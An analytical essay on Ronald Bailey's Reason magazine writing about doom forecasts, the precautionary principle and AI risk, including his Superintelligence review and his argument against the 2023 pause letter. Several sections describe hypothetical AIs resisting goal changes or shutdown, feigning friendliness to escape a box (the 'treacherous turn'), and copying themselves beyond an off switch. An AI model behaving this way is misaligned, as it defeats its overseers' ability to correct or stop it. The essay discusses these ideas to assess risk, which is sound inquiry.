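# Ronald Bailey on AI Risk and AI Progress in Reason Magazine

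## Ronald Bailey and his argument against predictions of catastrophe

Ronald Bailey is an American journalist and the science correspondent of *Reason*, a libertarian magazine that favors free markets and limited government. According to his *Reason* staff biography, he wrote for *Forbes* from 1987 to 1990, then produced public television series such as *TechnoPolitics*, and joined the magazine in 1997. Most of his work concerns the environment, biotechnology and the regulation of both. He has also covered artificial intelligence since at least 2007. In 2014 he endorsed much of *Superintelligence*, a book in which the philosopher Nick Bostrom argues that advanced AI could end in catastrophe, and in 2023 he argued against a pause in AI research.

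Four of his books bear on how he judges such warnings. *Eco-Scam* (1993) attacks prophecies of ecological collapse, and *The End of Doom* (2015) returns to the subject. *Liberation Biology* (2005) defends the biotechnology revolution. *Ten Global Trends Every Smart Person Should Know* (2020), which he wrote with Marian Tupy, presents data in charts, each with an explanation on the facing page. In a 2020 interview for HumanProgress, the website Tupy heads, Bailey told him that the economist Friedrich Hayek was the largest influence on his outlook. Another was Julian Simon, who held that human ingenuity could solve most of the problems that pessimists pointed to.

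An existential risk is one that could cause human extinction or permanently destroy humanity's prospects. Émile P. Torres's *Why superintelligence is a threat that should be taken seriously* (2017) defines an "existential threat" in nearly the same way. Superintelligence means a machine intellect far more capable than any human across nearly all fields. The intelligence explosion hypothesis holds that an AI good enough at designing AI could improve itself, and that each improved version would make the next improvements faster, taking AI from roughly human ability to superintelligence in a short time. People who worry about this fear that a machine with the wrong goals would become impossible to correct before anyone noticed the mistake.

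### The argument of *The End of Doom*

*The End of Doom* is a book about the environment, with chapters on population, natural resources, cancer, genetically modified crops, climate change, the loss of species and government rules for new technology. In *Using Our Heads*, an excerpt from the book's introduction, Bailey (2015) recalls that he had read the environmental classics of the 1960s and 1970s and expected a bleak future. Two decades later, civilization had not collapsed, so he asked the forecasters what had happened. Paul Ehrlich, the Stanford biologist who wrote *The Population Bomb*, told him that only the timing was off and that the famines would come between 2000 and 2010. Jay Forrester, whose computer model was the basis for *The Limits to Growth*, conceded that the book had overemphasized material resources.

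Bailey's argument starts from these failed predictions. He gave the figures in a long version of it for Reason, *The End of Doom*. Ehrlich predicted in 1968 that hundreds of millions of people would starve in the 1970s whatever anyone did. In 1990 he and his wife Anne predicted that starvation and disease would raise death rates over most of the planet. Instead, the global death rate fell from 9.7 per 1,000 people in 1990 to 7.9 about 25 years later. Birth rates were falling too. Bailey cites a comparison of 193 countries by the anthropologists Nicola Bulled and Richard Sosis, which found that women had 5.5 children on average where they could expect to live only 40 to 50 years, and 1.7 where they could expect to live more than 75. He therefore prefers a projection in which world population peaks at 9.6 billion around 2070 to the United Nations demographers' figure of about 11 billion in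 2100.

His second case, mass extinction, is less clear-cut. In 1970 S. Dillon Ripley, the head of the Smithsonian Institution, expected 75 to 80 percent of animal species to be extinct by 1995. In 1979 the biologist Norman Myers suggested that the world could lose a million species by 2000. Bailey compares these predictions with the 709 known species that the International Union for Conservation of Nature listed in 2013 as extinct since 1500. He also tests a newer warning from the biologist E. O. Wilson that half of all species could die out. Assuming 5 million species in total, he calculates that this would mean losing 71,000 a year, and contrasts that with the 500 a year he derives from estimates by Stuart Pimm and colleagues.

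Bailey makes a mistake in his arithmetic. He has half of species disappearing by the middle of the century, but Wilson, in the sentence Bailey quotes, says the end of the century. Using Wilson's date lowers the implied loss to about 29,000 species a year. That is nearly sixty times Pimm's figure of 500, so Bailey's contrast still holds. But a list of known extinctions leaves out every species that vanished before a biologist described it, and even 500 a year is a thousand times the natural rate. The old forecasts were badly wrong, but there may still be a serious extinction problem, and Bailey himself calls both estimates troubling.

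Bailey argues that the forecasts failed because people respond to a shortage by using less of the resource, looking for new sources and inventing substitutes, unlike deer, which overgraze a meadow and then starve. He cites the environmental researcher Vaclav Smil, who calculates that Americans needed about 10 ounces of material to produce a dollar's worth of value in 1920 and need about 2.5 ounces now. The economist Arnold Kling reports in *Ron Bailey’s New Book* that Bailey credits "open access" societies, roughly those in which anyone may start a business or an organization, with achieving sustainability, and expects closed ones to collapse.

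Bailey makes one large exception, for resources that nobody owns. Nobody has a reason to look after them, and he attributes almost all real environmental damage, from overfishing to air pollution, to this commons problem. The hole in the ozone layer was one example. In *Eco-Scam*, he thought the alarm was exaggerated but agreed that the world needed a treaty to phase out the chemicals responsible.

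### Precaution and permission

If innovation rescued people from the predicted disasters, then slowing it is itself a danger. On this basis, Bailey criticizes the precautionary principle, the rule that a new technology should be restricted until someone shows it to be safe enough. He takes the principle from a statement that 32 environmental activists drew up in 1998 at the Wingspread center in Wisconsin. It calls for precautionary measures against threats to health or the environment even before science has fully established cause and effect, and it puts the burden of proof on whoever proposes the activity.

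Bailey's first objection is that someone could see a "threat" in any activity. Taken literally, the precautionary principle therefore means never doing anything for the first time, a line that the journalist Gregg Easterbrook (2015) singled out for praise in *Have We Finally Reached Peak Environmental Doom?*. Bailey also thinks that people who apply the principle count only the risks they can see. Banning a pesticide lowers a feared risk of cancer but raises the risk of malaria, and longer drug trials catch more side effects while patients die waiting. His deepest objection, which he takes from Hayek, is that people gain knowledge through trial and error. In Reason's *Precautionary Principle*, a short post written while he was working on the book, Bailey quotes Hayek's description of a society that permits only actions with predictable results and so stops learning anything new.

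This is a good argument against the Wingspread text, which is a strong version of the principle. It has less force against milder versions, and it works only if people survive the error and have time to act on it, a condition Bailey seldom states.

The opposite rule is permissionless innovation, under which new technology is allowed by default and society deals with harms as they appear. Adam Thierer, who wrote a book with that title, described the rule's limits in Technology Liberation Front's *Wendell Wallach on the Challenge of Engineering Better Technology Ethics* (2016). He wants people to be free to experiment in the vast majority of cases, but accepts at least a light form of precaution where the harm is highly probable, physical, immediate, irreversible and catastrophic. His examples are the restrictions on owning uranium and bazookas.

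### How much a record of failed warnings proves

Bailey's general reasoning is a track-record argument: earlier warnings of catastrophe, many from eminent people, proved false, so a new one deserves doubt from the start. This is a sensible starting presumption, but its strength should depend on whether the new warning resembles the old ones and whether the sample of old ones is fair. Bailey's sample leans toward the famous failures. The ozone warning, which led to a treaty and then to signs of recovery, should count too. Extinction warnings also pose a special problem, because nobody would survive to record a correct one. Survivors would therefore see a perfect record of false alarms however large the danger had been. This doesn't excuse Ehrlich's failed predictions, because people would have survived to record the famines he predicted.

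Roger Pielke Jr., a science policy scholar at the University of Colorado, disputes Bailey's claim that innovation averted a disaster. Bailey reprinted Pielke's review in full, with a reply, in *Malthusians v. Cornucopians, a more critical review of The End of Doom*. Pielke agrees that the population forecasts were wildly wrong, but he denies that the Green Revolution, the spread of high-yielding wheat and other crops to India and elsewhere, proved them wrong. Drawing on the historian Nick Cullather, he argues that President Lyndon Johnson had talked up a looming Indian famine to save a food aid program that Congress doubted. He adds that the International Food Policy Research Institute concluded in 2003 that without the Green Revolution, rich countries would have grown more food, trade would have shifted, and there would probably have been no world food crisis.

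Bailey replied that the Nobel committee had honored the plant breeder Norman Borlaug for helping to feed a hungry world, and that India's wheat harvest jumped 45 percent in 1968. The harvest figure is the better evidence because it shows that the new supply was real and large, though not that people would have starved without it. Bailey could have drawn a stronger reply from Pielke's own evidence. If farmers elsewhere would have grown more food and traders would have moved it, markets would still have met the shortage in another way. The exchange leaves Bailey's general mechanism reasonably intact but undermines his favorite example of it.

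He closed the reply by boasting that "My predictions have consistently proven right and theirs wrong." His own account of his views on climate change shows that this is too strong. In the 1990s he doubted that man-made warming would become a significant problem. He told HumanProgress that the data became overwhelming around 2005, and that after he said so in public, a number of friends in Washington policy circles stopped speaking to him for a while. Easterbrook thought the early doubt was reasonable for its time and gave him credit for changing his mind. He deserves that credit, but the people sounding the alarm were closer to the truth than he was. Bailey still expects ingenuity to handle the problem, chiefly by making clean energy cheaper than fossil fuels.

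Researchers at Yale's Cultural Cognition Project find that people who combine individualist and hierarchical values tend to doubt claims of environmental and technological risk. Bailey tells his readers that he is an Individualist and that they should be skeptical of him for that reason, and of themselves too.

### The quarrel with Wendell Wallach

In *Riding the Techstorm*, a review for Reason of Wendell Wallach's *A Dangerous Master* (2015), Bailey applied the same reasoning to technology in general. Wallach, a bioethicist at Yale, fears that a "techstorm" of discoveries will escape human control. Bailey begins by declaring his bias. He writes that technological progress is "going way too slowly" and asks where the cancer cures, artery-clearing nanobots and self-flying cars are.

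Wallach wants innovation to move at a "humanly manageable pace", with more control early on, before a technology becomes too entrenched to change. His main proposal is a Governance Coordinating Committee for each emerging field, led by respected "accomplished elders". Eleonore Pauwels's sympathetic review in Issues in Science and Technology, *Surviving the Techstorm*, describes such a committee as a good-faith broker that looks for gaps and conflicts among the bodies already working in a field. Wallach would also have panels of ordinary citizens advise lawmakers. He relies mostly on soft tools such as industry standards and codes of conduct, backed by government authority, and he admits that precaution can delay useful research and put a country at a disadvantage. He asks for an outright ban on one technology, autonomous weapons.

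Bailey sees the committees as gatekeepers that would give or refuse everyone else permission to innovate. He has some basis for this, because Wallach writes that they would "oversee the industries" that each field creates. But in a passage that Thierer quotes, Wallach also says that they would work with existing institutions and would not function as a regulatory body, so "gatekeepers" is unfair to the proposal as written. Thierer, who shares most of Bailey's views, asks harder questions: what happens to a developer who ignores the guidelines, what stops established companies or a technology's loudest enemies from taking over a committee, and when soft guidance should give way to law. He finds no clear test in Wallach's book for answering the last question.

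The best passage in Bailey's review concerns ozone. Wallach had observed that nobody could have foreseen what spray-can propellants would do to the upper atmosphere. Bailey answers that, if so, no committee would have stopped them either, and that people banned the chemicals by treaty after finding the damage. (He calls them hydrofluorocarbons, but they were chlorofluorocarbons, as his own book says.) The example shows that foresight has limits and that correction can work. But the correction required a binding international ban, and the ozone layer deteriorated slowly enough for the ban to come in time.

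Bailey says almost nothing about AI in the review. He mentions Wallach's worry that intelligent robots might put people out of work, but answers it only with his general defense of technologies that people freely choose. A press release for Wallach's book, The Hastings Center's *A Dangerous Master* (2015), lists AI among the fields that carry catastrophic hazards. But in an interview, Carnegie Council's *The Pros, Cons, and Ethical Dilemmas of Artificial Intelligence* (2016), Wallach called superintelligence "a very distant prospect" and said that many people doubted it was achievable. He still applauded the engineers who were starting to work on controlling it, because by the time anyone knew whether such a machine was possible, it might be too late to manage it. When the book was reissued in 2024, he acknowledged in Carnegie Council's *The Intersection of AI, Ethics, & Humanity, with Wendell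 Wallach* (2024) that it predated large language models, the technology behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, but held that the foundational issues were much the same.

Neither *The End of Doom* nor the Wallach review settles anything about AI, and whether their reasoning applies to it still has to be tested. Human extinction through an intelligence explosion would meet Thierer's conditions for precaution that a harm be physical, catastrophic and irreversible, but whether it is probable or near is disputed. Bailey's method of letting people try things and repair the damage afterward suits AI as long as the damage leaves people able to make repairs.

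## His reports on superintelligence, 2007 to 2014

Bailey had been writing about machine intelligence for eight years when he reviewed Wallach. Between 2007 and 2009 he covered three conferences that discussed it, and in 2014 he reviewed Bostrom's *Superintelligence*. He took the danger far more seriously in these pieces than a reader of *The End of Doom* would expect. But most of the text is reporting, and his own opinions tend to come in asides and closing paragraphs.

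### The 2007 Singularity Summit

The "singularity" is the point at which machines smarter than people begin to drive events. The science fiction writer Vernor Vinge borrowed the word from the physics of black holes because he thought nobody could see what lay beyond that point. In September 2007, the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence hosted about 600 people in San Francisco to discuss the idea. Eliezer Yudkowsky had co-founded the institute, which was later renamed the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. Its main aim was "friendly AI", which then meant an advanced AI whose goals are safe for humans and is close to what people now call "aligned AI".

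In *Will Super Smart Artificial Intelligences Keep Humans Around As Pets?*, Bailey (2007) reported that Yudkowsky divided the subject into three schools of thought. Vinge's school, the Event Horizon, holds that nobody can predict a future shaped by minds greater than ours. The Accelerationists, led by the inventor Ray Kurzweil, extrapolate from the exponential improvement of information technology. The Intelligence Explosion school goes back to the mathematician I. J. Good. Bailey reported without comment that Yudkowsky told the audience the three ideas support each other but do not require each other.

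In his own summary from the same month, Yudkowsky (2007) added that the strong versions of the three ideas tend to contradict each other. Smooth curves can't predict the date of every later invention if progress suddenly speeds up once machines take over the research, and nobody can forecast anything if the future is unknowable. The schools also imply different dangers. In Kurzweil's future, people merge with their computers and become the superintelligence, so no separate machine takes over. The fear of a machine with the wrong goals applies mainly to Good's version.

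Yudkowsky also said that a mind running a million times faster than a human brain could do a year's worth of thinking every 31 seconds, a figure Bailey printed again in 2008 and 2014. A year has about 31.5 million seconds, and dividing by a million gives 31.5 seconds. At that rate, one day would hold about 2,700 years of thought. The million is an assumption based on a comparison between the processing speeds of brains and computers. Faster thinking also would not speed up some things, such as an experiment that has to wait for cells to grow.

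The most detailed argument about risk at the summit came from the computer scientist Stephen Omohundro. He reasoned that an AI able to improve itself would turn into an extremely rational economic agent, one that always picks the action that best satisfies its utility function, the measure by which it ranks outcomes. In Omohundro (2007), *The nature of self-improving artificial intelligence*, he derives this from John von Neumann's work on the foundations of microeconomics and names four drives that follow:

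- Efficiency: the AI makes the most of its physical and computing resources.
- Self-preservation: it protects itself and its utility function, for example by keeping backups.
- Acquisition: it gathers more resources, because almost any goal is easier to reach with more of them.
- Creativity: it looks for new ways to satisfy its utility function.

Even without malice, a machine with a harmless-sounding goal would compete with people for energy and materials and resist anyone who tried to stop it. Omohundro's remedy was to teach AIs the best human values, such as love and compassion. Bailey himself commented that, if Omohundro was right, there were good reasons to doubt that a relentless maximizer would be friendly to inefficient humans.

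### Who should own a dangerous AI?

Charles Harper of the Templeton Foundation told the summit that science creates new powers faster than cultures learn to use them well. Bailey thought modern history refuted Harper, since more people than ever were rich, educated and free, and violence per head had fallen even with the wars of the 20th century. Bailey was applying the track-record argument to AI, but in his next paragraph he granted that it is reasonable to ask whether such machines are too dangerous to build.

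The bioethicist James Hughes suggested treating AI like nuclear weapons and letting only governments own it. Bailey objected. The economist Robin Hanson had compared corporations to superhuman psychopaths that people had learned to live with, and Bailey extended the comparison to governments, which he blamed for most of the 262 million violent deaths of the 20th century. He also doubted that anyone could permanently stop actual psychopaths from building an AI in secret. If no one could, he concluded, everyone should hope for and support the Singularity Institute's efforts to create friendly AI first.

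This was a libertarian approach to AI safety. Bailey trusted neither a ban nor a state monopoly, which left a private research group that had to build superintelligence before anyone else. His case against the monopoly is good but incomplete, because whoever built the first superintelligence would have more power than any government in history, and he did not explain who would restrain them. His report comes closest to an answer when it describes the researcher J. Storrs Hall's proposal to publish the source code of AIs, on the theory that people can trust what they can inspect, but publication would also give the code to the secret builders Bailey was worried about.

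### Oxford, 2008

In July 2008 Bailey went to Oxford for a conference on global catastrophic risks. The Future of Humanity Institute, which Bostrom directed, organized the conference and paid Bailey's travel expenses. Bailey disclosed this at the end of his dispatches and added that the institute had put no conditions on his reporting. The funding does not seem to have made him very deferential to the organizers, since he spent most of his second dispatch making fun of their keynote speaker.

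That speaker was Sir Crispin Tickell, a former British diplomat who warned of overpopulation, dwindling resources and climate change. In Reason's *Will Humanity Survive the 21st Century?*, Bailey calls him an old-fashioned "Green catastrophist". He disputes the claim that water wars could dominate the century, citing research showing that countries sharing rivers usually cooperate. Tickell hoped for a world of 2.5 billion people by 2100, and Bailey points out that this was the population in 1950, when Tickell was twenty. When Bailey brought up his 1990 interview with Ehrlich over wine, Tickell excused himself, saying he had an urgent appointment.

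He treated the AI talk differently. In his closing dispatch, Reason's *The End of Humanity*, he writes that the conference "trotted out" the old neo-Malthusian fears that population will outrun resources, but that these threats were minor compared with malicious human ingenuity. One speaker estimated that a full nuclear war would immediately kill 105 to 230 million Americans and 28 to 56 million Russians. Bailey reports that the presenters did not consider even this an existential risk. He then states, without attributing the claim to anyone, that self-improving AI and nanotechnology would be existential risks.

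The two groups were less sharply divided than that. Reason's earlier dispatch reported that Bostrom listed nuclear war, engineered plagues and nanotechnology arms races among the biggest risks, but not AI. The organizers also gave participants an informal questionnaire. *Global Catastrophic Risks Survey* (Sandberg and Bostrom, 2008) reports that participants put AI near the top, with a median guess for extinction by 2100 of 5 percent each for superintelligent AI and nanotechnology weapons, 4 percent for all wars together and 1 percent for nuclear wars. Sandberg and Bostrom warned readers to treat these numbers with caution.

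At Oxford, Yudkowsky began his case with a diagram of all possible minds, in which humans were a small dot. Two AIs could differ far more than people differ from chimpanzees, so a friendly one would be unlikely to arise by chance. People would have nowhere to hide from a hostile superintelligence, and they could not learn from their first failure because they would get only one chance. He thought that someone would eventually build such a machine, since nobody could control the spread of computers, and that neither money nor regulation offered an easy solution. He wanted a lot of mathematical research. Bailey fairly called this recommendation "somewhat self-serving", since Yudkowsky worked for an institute that did the research, but did not dispute the argument.

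The nanotechnology speakers, Michael Treder and Chris Phoenix, feared desktop factories that could make weapons as easily as water filters. Phoenix thought attack would be easier than defense. Bailey replied mildly to all this, quoting the historian Arnold Toynbee's remark that humanity had been safer when it was defenseless against tigers than now that it was defenseless against itself. Bailey said he didn't think Toynbee was right, "but it's worth thinking about."

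The conference had also given Bailey an argument he could have used to dismiss the AI talk. In Reason's *TEOTWAWKI!*, filed before the conference opened, he set environmental prophets beside believers in the Mayan calendar and the Book of Revelation, and looked forward to Steve Rayner's lecture on what modern doomsaying shares with older superstition. Rayner's criteria, given in the Global Catastrophic Risks Conference's *Lecture Abstracts* (2008), are that a superhuman force intervenes in human affairs and that people must reform to escape it or build a better order after it. A machine with "god-like powers", Bailey's phrase, fits the first criterion better than a famine does. Hughes applied the idea to technology in his abstract, warning of "techno-apocalyptic" thinking. Bailey never applies this suspicion to Yudkowsky in his closing dispatch. A resemblance to prophecy doesn't show that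 either Yudkowsky or Tickell was wrong.

### The 2009 summit

The Singularity Institute's 2009 summit, in New York, drew about 900 people. In *Will Our Robot Overlords Be Friendly?*, Bailey reports that several speakers hoped to scan human brains and run them as software. Such an AI would start out with human values. He remarks that guaranteeing friendliness is much harder "if the AIs aren't made of people".

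For the harder case, the philosopher David Chalmers suggested growing the AI inside a leak-proof computing environment. People would watch how it evolved and let it out if it turned out to be nice. Kurzweil objected that this could not work because someone would have to look inside to judge the AI. He argued that a mind so much smarter than its observers would become aware of them and manipulate them into letting it out, which it could do simply by pretending to be friendly.

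Bailey's short account makes the proposal look weaker than it was. David Wood attended the talk and recorded Chalmers's rules in *The Leakproof Singularity and Simulation* (Wood 2009). They were to build the AI in a simulated world, give it no external input and no way out, and go slowly. The main point was to stop information from leaking in. An AI that knew nothing about its observers would find it hard to exploit their weaknesses, and they could watch it without revealing anything to it. This answers only half of Kurzweil's objection, because an AI that merely suspects it is being tested still has a reason to behave well until the test is over. Sealing the AI off would also make it nearly useless, since nobody could give it a real problem to solve.

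Peter Thiel, the co-founder of PayPal and a backer of the institute, then asked the audience which of seven futures worried them most. Bailey estimated the raised hands by eye:

| Scenario | Bailey's estimate |
|---|---|
| Robots kill everyone | 5 percent |
| Biotech terrorism | 30 percent |
| Runaway nanotechnology | 5 percent |
| An Israel–Iran nuclear war that spreads | 25 percent |
| A totalitarian world state | 10 percent |
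| Runaway global warming | 5 percent |
| The singularity takes too long | 30 percent |

These figures add up to 110 percent. A reporter for The New Atlantis separately estimated about 10 percent for the robots and the same 30 percent for the slow singularity, which got laughter and applause. That reporter's figures for just five of the scenarios add up to 105 percent. Both observers were guessing, and some people may have raised their hands more than once.

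At a meeting called by an institute that existed to prevent an AI catastrophe, several times as many people feared delay as feared the machines. Thiel also feared delay, arguing that without fast growth Americans might have to save 40 percent of their incomes and retire at 80. Bailey reported this without comment, though it is close to his own complaint in the Wallach review that technology moves too slowly. He ended his report with Anna Salamon of the institute, who compared controlling an intelligence explosion to putting a leash on an exploding atomic bomb.

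### The review of *Superintelligence*

Bailey's review of Bostrom's book appeared online in September 2014, and a shorter version ran in Reason's December issue. In *Will Superintelligent Machines Destroy Humanity?*, he describes four ways Bostrom thinks superintelligence might arise. Two of them involve enhancing people. Parents could select embryos over many laboratory generations until the average IQ reached about 300, or surgeons could connect brains to computers. Bostrom thinks both methods are too clumsy and limited to produce superintelligence, though smarter people might build superintelligent machines sooner.

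The other two routes lead to a digital mind. Whole brain emulation means mapping a human brain down to its synapses, the connections between its nerve cells, and running the result as software that might then improve itself. Programmers could instead write a "seed AI" that understands its own workings well enough to redesign them. Bailey also reports survey figures about when a human-level machine might arrive, and the claim that superintelligence could follow within days, hours or even seconds.

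Bostrom sorts possible safeguards into capability control, which limits what the AI can do, and motivation selection, which shapes what it wants. Bailey's example of capability control is a box, in which the AI has no direct access to the outside world and only answers questions. Bostrom expects a superintelligence to talk its way out, since human beings "are not secure systems", which is the same objection Kurzweil raised. In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2014) also covers kinds of capability control that Bailey omits, such as stunting, which deliberately limits the system, and tripwires, which shut it down at signs of danger.

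The simplest form of motivation selection is to write the goal in directly, which can go badly wrong. An AI told to maximize human pleasure might fill vats with trillions of human dopamine circuits and keep them permanently drugged. Bostrom therefore prefers an indirect instruction to do what people would have wanted if they had thought about it long and carefully. Bailey traces this to Yudkowsky's "coherent extrapolated volition", in which the AI must first work out what humanity as a whole would really want. A third option is to start with an emulated brain that already has decent values, and Bailey advises choosing that brain wisely.

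### Why there may be only one chance

Bostrom emphasizes motivation selection most because he thinks people may have to get it right the first time. An AI with one goal can predict that a version of itself with a different goal would do less to achieve the original one. It therefore has a reason to prevent changes to its goals, whatever they are, as Omohundro had argued in 2007. A weak machine can do little to prevent them, but a superintelligence could stop anyone from replacing or rewriting it, so a mistake in its goals would become permanent at about the time it became dangerous.

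In *Nick Bostrom on the Dangers of Superintelligent Machines*, an excerpt from the book, Bostrom explains why good results from testing a machine while it is still weak might mean little. He imagines years in which smarter machines are safer, with fewer car crashes and more accurate weapons. Researchers then test a seed AI in a sealed environment, and it cooperates, either because it has worked out that cooperation gets it released or because it hasn't yet found the harmful way to reach its goal. Once it is strong enough, it stops cooperating, which Bostrom calls the treacherous turn.

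In the same passage, Bostrom lists what would count against anyone who still objected at that stage, starting with a history of alarmists "being repeatedly proven wrong." Bailey makes that argument against Ehrlich. Bostrom answers that a good record with weak machines is little evidence about strong ones. Bailey's review mentions neither this passage nor the treacherous turn, so he accepted the one-chance argument without addressing the part most relevant to his own work.

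Bailey accepts Bostrom's argument with little hedging. He writes that Bostrom is "most likely right" that people could not switch off a superintelligent AI or change its goals once it existed. He adds that Bostrom makes "a strong case" that surviving the intelligence explosion is humanity's essential task in this age. He goes further than Bostrom by referring to the "coming" intelligence explosion, whereas Bostrom says in his preface that superintelligence seems only somewhat likely this century and that many of his points are probably wrong.

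By then Bailey had been attacking prophecies of doom for more than twenty years. His agreement with Bostrom is consistent with that work, although he doesn't explain why. He thinks the famine forecasts failed because people notice a shortage and respond to it, whereas Bostrom describes an error after which nobody can respond. The warning deserves some weight because such a practiced skeptic found it convincing. But since 2007 he had been hearing it from people whom a self-described Individualist would find easier to believe than his usual opponents. Yudkowsky and Thiel were enthusiasts for technology who expected immense benefits if things went well, and Yudkowsky asked for mathematicians, whereas Tickell wanted new thinking on global governance.

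### Where Bailey disagreed

He had two reservations. First, he thought Bostrom had dismissed links between brains and computers too hastily. He suggested that later in the century, injected nanobots might connect a brain directly to massive computing power. Machines would do most of the thinking, and the brain would supply the values and goals. This is close to Kurzweil's future. But if the machine half ran a million times faster than the brain, as in the 31-second sum, it would do more than eleven days of thinking for every second the brain spent deciding. The brain could steer the machine only if the machine faithfully served the brain's goals, and getting a machine to do that is the problem Bostrom started with. The magazine version omits the nanobots and says only that advances in technology could overcome Bostrom's doubts.

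His second reservation was political. Bostrom wanted research to advance slowly, through a worldwide collaboration, under the principle that superintelligence should be for the benefit of all humanity. Bailey called this "a nice sentiment" but thought it unlikely to win universal agreement among rival countries and companies. Bostrom was not much more hopeful. In Noema's *AI Could Doom The Human Race Within A Century, Oxford Professor Says*, he said that a sane and well-organized humanity would postpone superintelligence until it knew how to build it safely. Bailey's doubt was realistic, but a lack of agreement makes the danger worse, because if people get only one chance and rivals are racing to build superintelligence, someone is likely to build it before they are ready. Bailey did not pursue this implication. He also did not object to Bostrom's preference for slow progress, though nine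 years later he would argue against a pause.

### A critic who was not persuaded

Ernest Davis, a computer scientist at New York University, reviewed the same book in October 2014 in *Ethical Guidelines for A Superintelligence* (Davis, 2014) and rejected most of what Bailey had accepted. He praises Bostrom's survey of the routes to superintelligence but thinks the rest of the book depends on treating intelligence as a single quantity that can grow almost without limit. He points out that running a machine faster only saves time, since a slow computer can do whatever a fast one can if its owner is willing to wait. He also doubts that more intelligence always brings more power. Bostrom expects a superintelligence to compare to people as people compare to mice, and Davis asks what happens if it is more like an elephant compared to a mouse.

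Bailey asked neither of these good questions. Saving time can be decisive against an opponent who is also trying to act, but the 31-second figure alone doesn't show that a fast machine would have better ideas than people do.

Davis is less convincing on control. He says an off switch is "very easily done" by putting a device inside the robot, out of its reach, that cuts the power on a signal. That would work on a machine that stays in one place and whose owners know they should stop it. It would do much less against software that has copied itself elsewhere, or an AI that has given its owners every reason to leave it running. Bailey was right to side with Bostrom here if the machine is as capable as Bostrom assumes.

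Davis also thinks ethics is one of the easier problems in AI. A machine able to manipulate people would need to understand their morals, and he sees no great technical difficulty in getting it to follow them. He proposes naming a set of admirable people and forbidding the AI to do anything most of them would have seriously disapproved of. They must be dead so that the AI can't manipulate their preferences. This neatly uses the machine's own knowledge to define the rule, and it resembles Bostrom's indirect instruction more than Davis acknowledges. But an AI can know exactly what people would condemn and still have no motive to avoid it, so someone must make it care about the rule before it is powerful enough to refuse.

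Although Davis thought Bostrom's fears overblown, he had no objection to halting AI research far short of human intelligence through restrictions like the guidelines biologists drew up at Asilomar for recombinant DNA. Bailey found the fears largely justified but proposed no restrictions.

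## His 2023 case against pausing AI research

In March 2023 OpenAI released GPT-4, then the most capable language model open to the public. Later that month the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on large-scale dangers from technology, published an open letter asking AI laboratories to pause training of systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. Elon Musk and Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak were among the first to sign, and more than 31,000 people eventually did.

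Bailey answered twice. His first reply, *Elon Musk, Andrew Yang, and Steve Wozniak Propose an A.I. 'Pause'* (2023), appeared on March 30. He then rewrote it for the July issue as *Don't 'Pause' A.I. Research* (2023). The argument of the July version has four premises:

1. People are terrible at predicting catastrophe. In 1963 the philosopher Bertrand Russell put the odds at three to one against humanity surviving the century. Ehrlich predicted mass famine, Ripley mass extinction, and the geologist Colin Campbell an oil crisis that might even end the species. Readers should therefore take fears about AI with a grain of salt.
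2. The pause letter would permit powerful AI only once people are confident that its effects will be positive and its risks manageable. That demands nearly perfect foresight, which nobody has.
3. People gain knowledge and develop technology by trial and error, and OpenAI was already working this way.
4. Nobody knows yet how future AIs will fail, so it is too early to regulate them. Bailey takes this premise from Robin Hanson.

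He concludes that OpenAI was right to carry on. In the March version, he also argued that a moratorium would delay the benefits of AI and that China would be unlikely to join it, but he later dropped both points.

### What the letter and Yudkowsky asked for

The request was narrower than the title of Bailey's article suggests. The Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023) asked for a pause only in training systems more powerful than GPT-4, not "a pause on AI development in general". Laboratories and outside experts would use the time to write shared safety rules, which independent auditors would enforce. The letter called on governments to impose the pause if laboratories did not stop quickly. In *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023), the institute said people could keep using existing systems and suggested measuring a system's power by the computation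 used to train it.

Bailey quotes the request accurately. His second premise rests on one sentence about confidence, but he leaves out the next one, in which the signatories want that confidence to "increase with the magnitude of a system's potential effects". Elsewhere they ask for systems that are "safe beyond a reasonable doubt", which sounds closer to what Bailey feared, but a footnote compares this to an international principle against "unreasonable safety risk", a much easier test. The signatories never settled how strict they meant to be. Bailey's old objection to the precautionary principle applies in full if they meant the strict standard, but the milder one requires about as much foresight as engineers need to certify an aircraft. The six-month pause required hardly any foresight, since not knowing what comes next is a good reason to pause.

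Yudkowsky refused to sign because he thought six months was far too little, though better than nothing. In an essay for TIME, he wrote that if anyone built a superhumanly smart AI under anything like present conditions, everyone on Earth would most likely die. He proposed a plan he did not expect anyone to adopt: an indefinite, worldwide ban on large training runs, with no exception for governments or militaries, and a ceiling on computing power that would fall over the years. Under this plan, if a country outside the agreement built a large computing cluster, others should be willing to bomb it, even at some risk of nuclear retaliation.

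Bailey garbles Yudkowsky's essay by quoting him as saying that "we need to shut it all down" and then, immediately afterward, "If we actually do this, we are all going to die." A reader would take "this" to mean the shutdown, but in the essay it means going ahead with superhuman AI unprepared.

### How much the failed forecasts count

Ehrlich's and Ripley's predictions are fair evidence about forecasters, and they are worth remembering when reading a confident expert on AI. Campbell's is a weaker example because Bailey dates it inconsistently. In March Bailey wrote that oil production had failed to peak in 2006, but in July he wrote that Campbell had expected the peak around 2022. If 2022 is right, the forecast had only just come due, and the wars and famines that Campbell expected to follow would have had little time to start.

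Russell's forecast is the only one of the four that is mainly about human extinction, so nobody would have survived to record that he was right. Humanity's survival is still evidence against his forecast. His odds work out to a 25 percent chance of humanity reaching the end of the century. If a skeptic in 1963 had put that chance at 99 percent, the skeptic's probability would have been about four times Russell's (0.99 / 0.25). Someone who had found the two equally credible should now be about 80 percent sure of the skeptic's view.

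Now replace Russell with someone who gave survival a 90 percent chance. The ratio is 0.99 / 0.90, or 1.1, which moves a person from even odds to about 52 percent. It would take about 14 independent warnings of this kind, all followed by survival, to count as heavily as Russell's one. Yet a 10 percent chance of extinction is an enormous danger. Bailey's record is good evidence against people who were nearly sure of doom and almost none against people who thought it merely possible. (Some philosophers would go further and say that people should learn nothing from a survival they could not have failed to observe. That would weaken the record even more.)

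Yudkowsky is in the first group, but he predicts that everyone will die *if* someone builds a superhuman AI without far better preparation. Nobody had built one when Bailey wrote, so people's survival up to then was not evidence against his prediction. If people later built such a machine carelessly and lived, and Yudkowsky had given survival a 5 percent chance, the same arithmetic would count about 20 to 1 against him.

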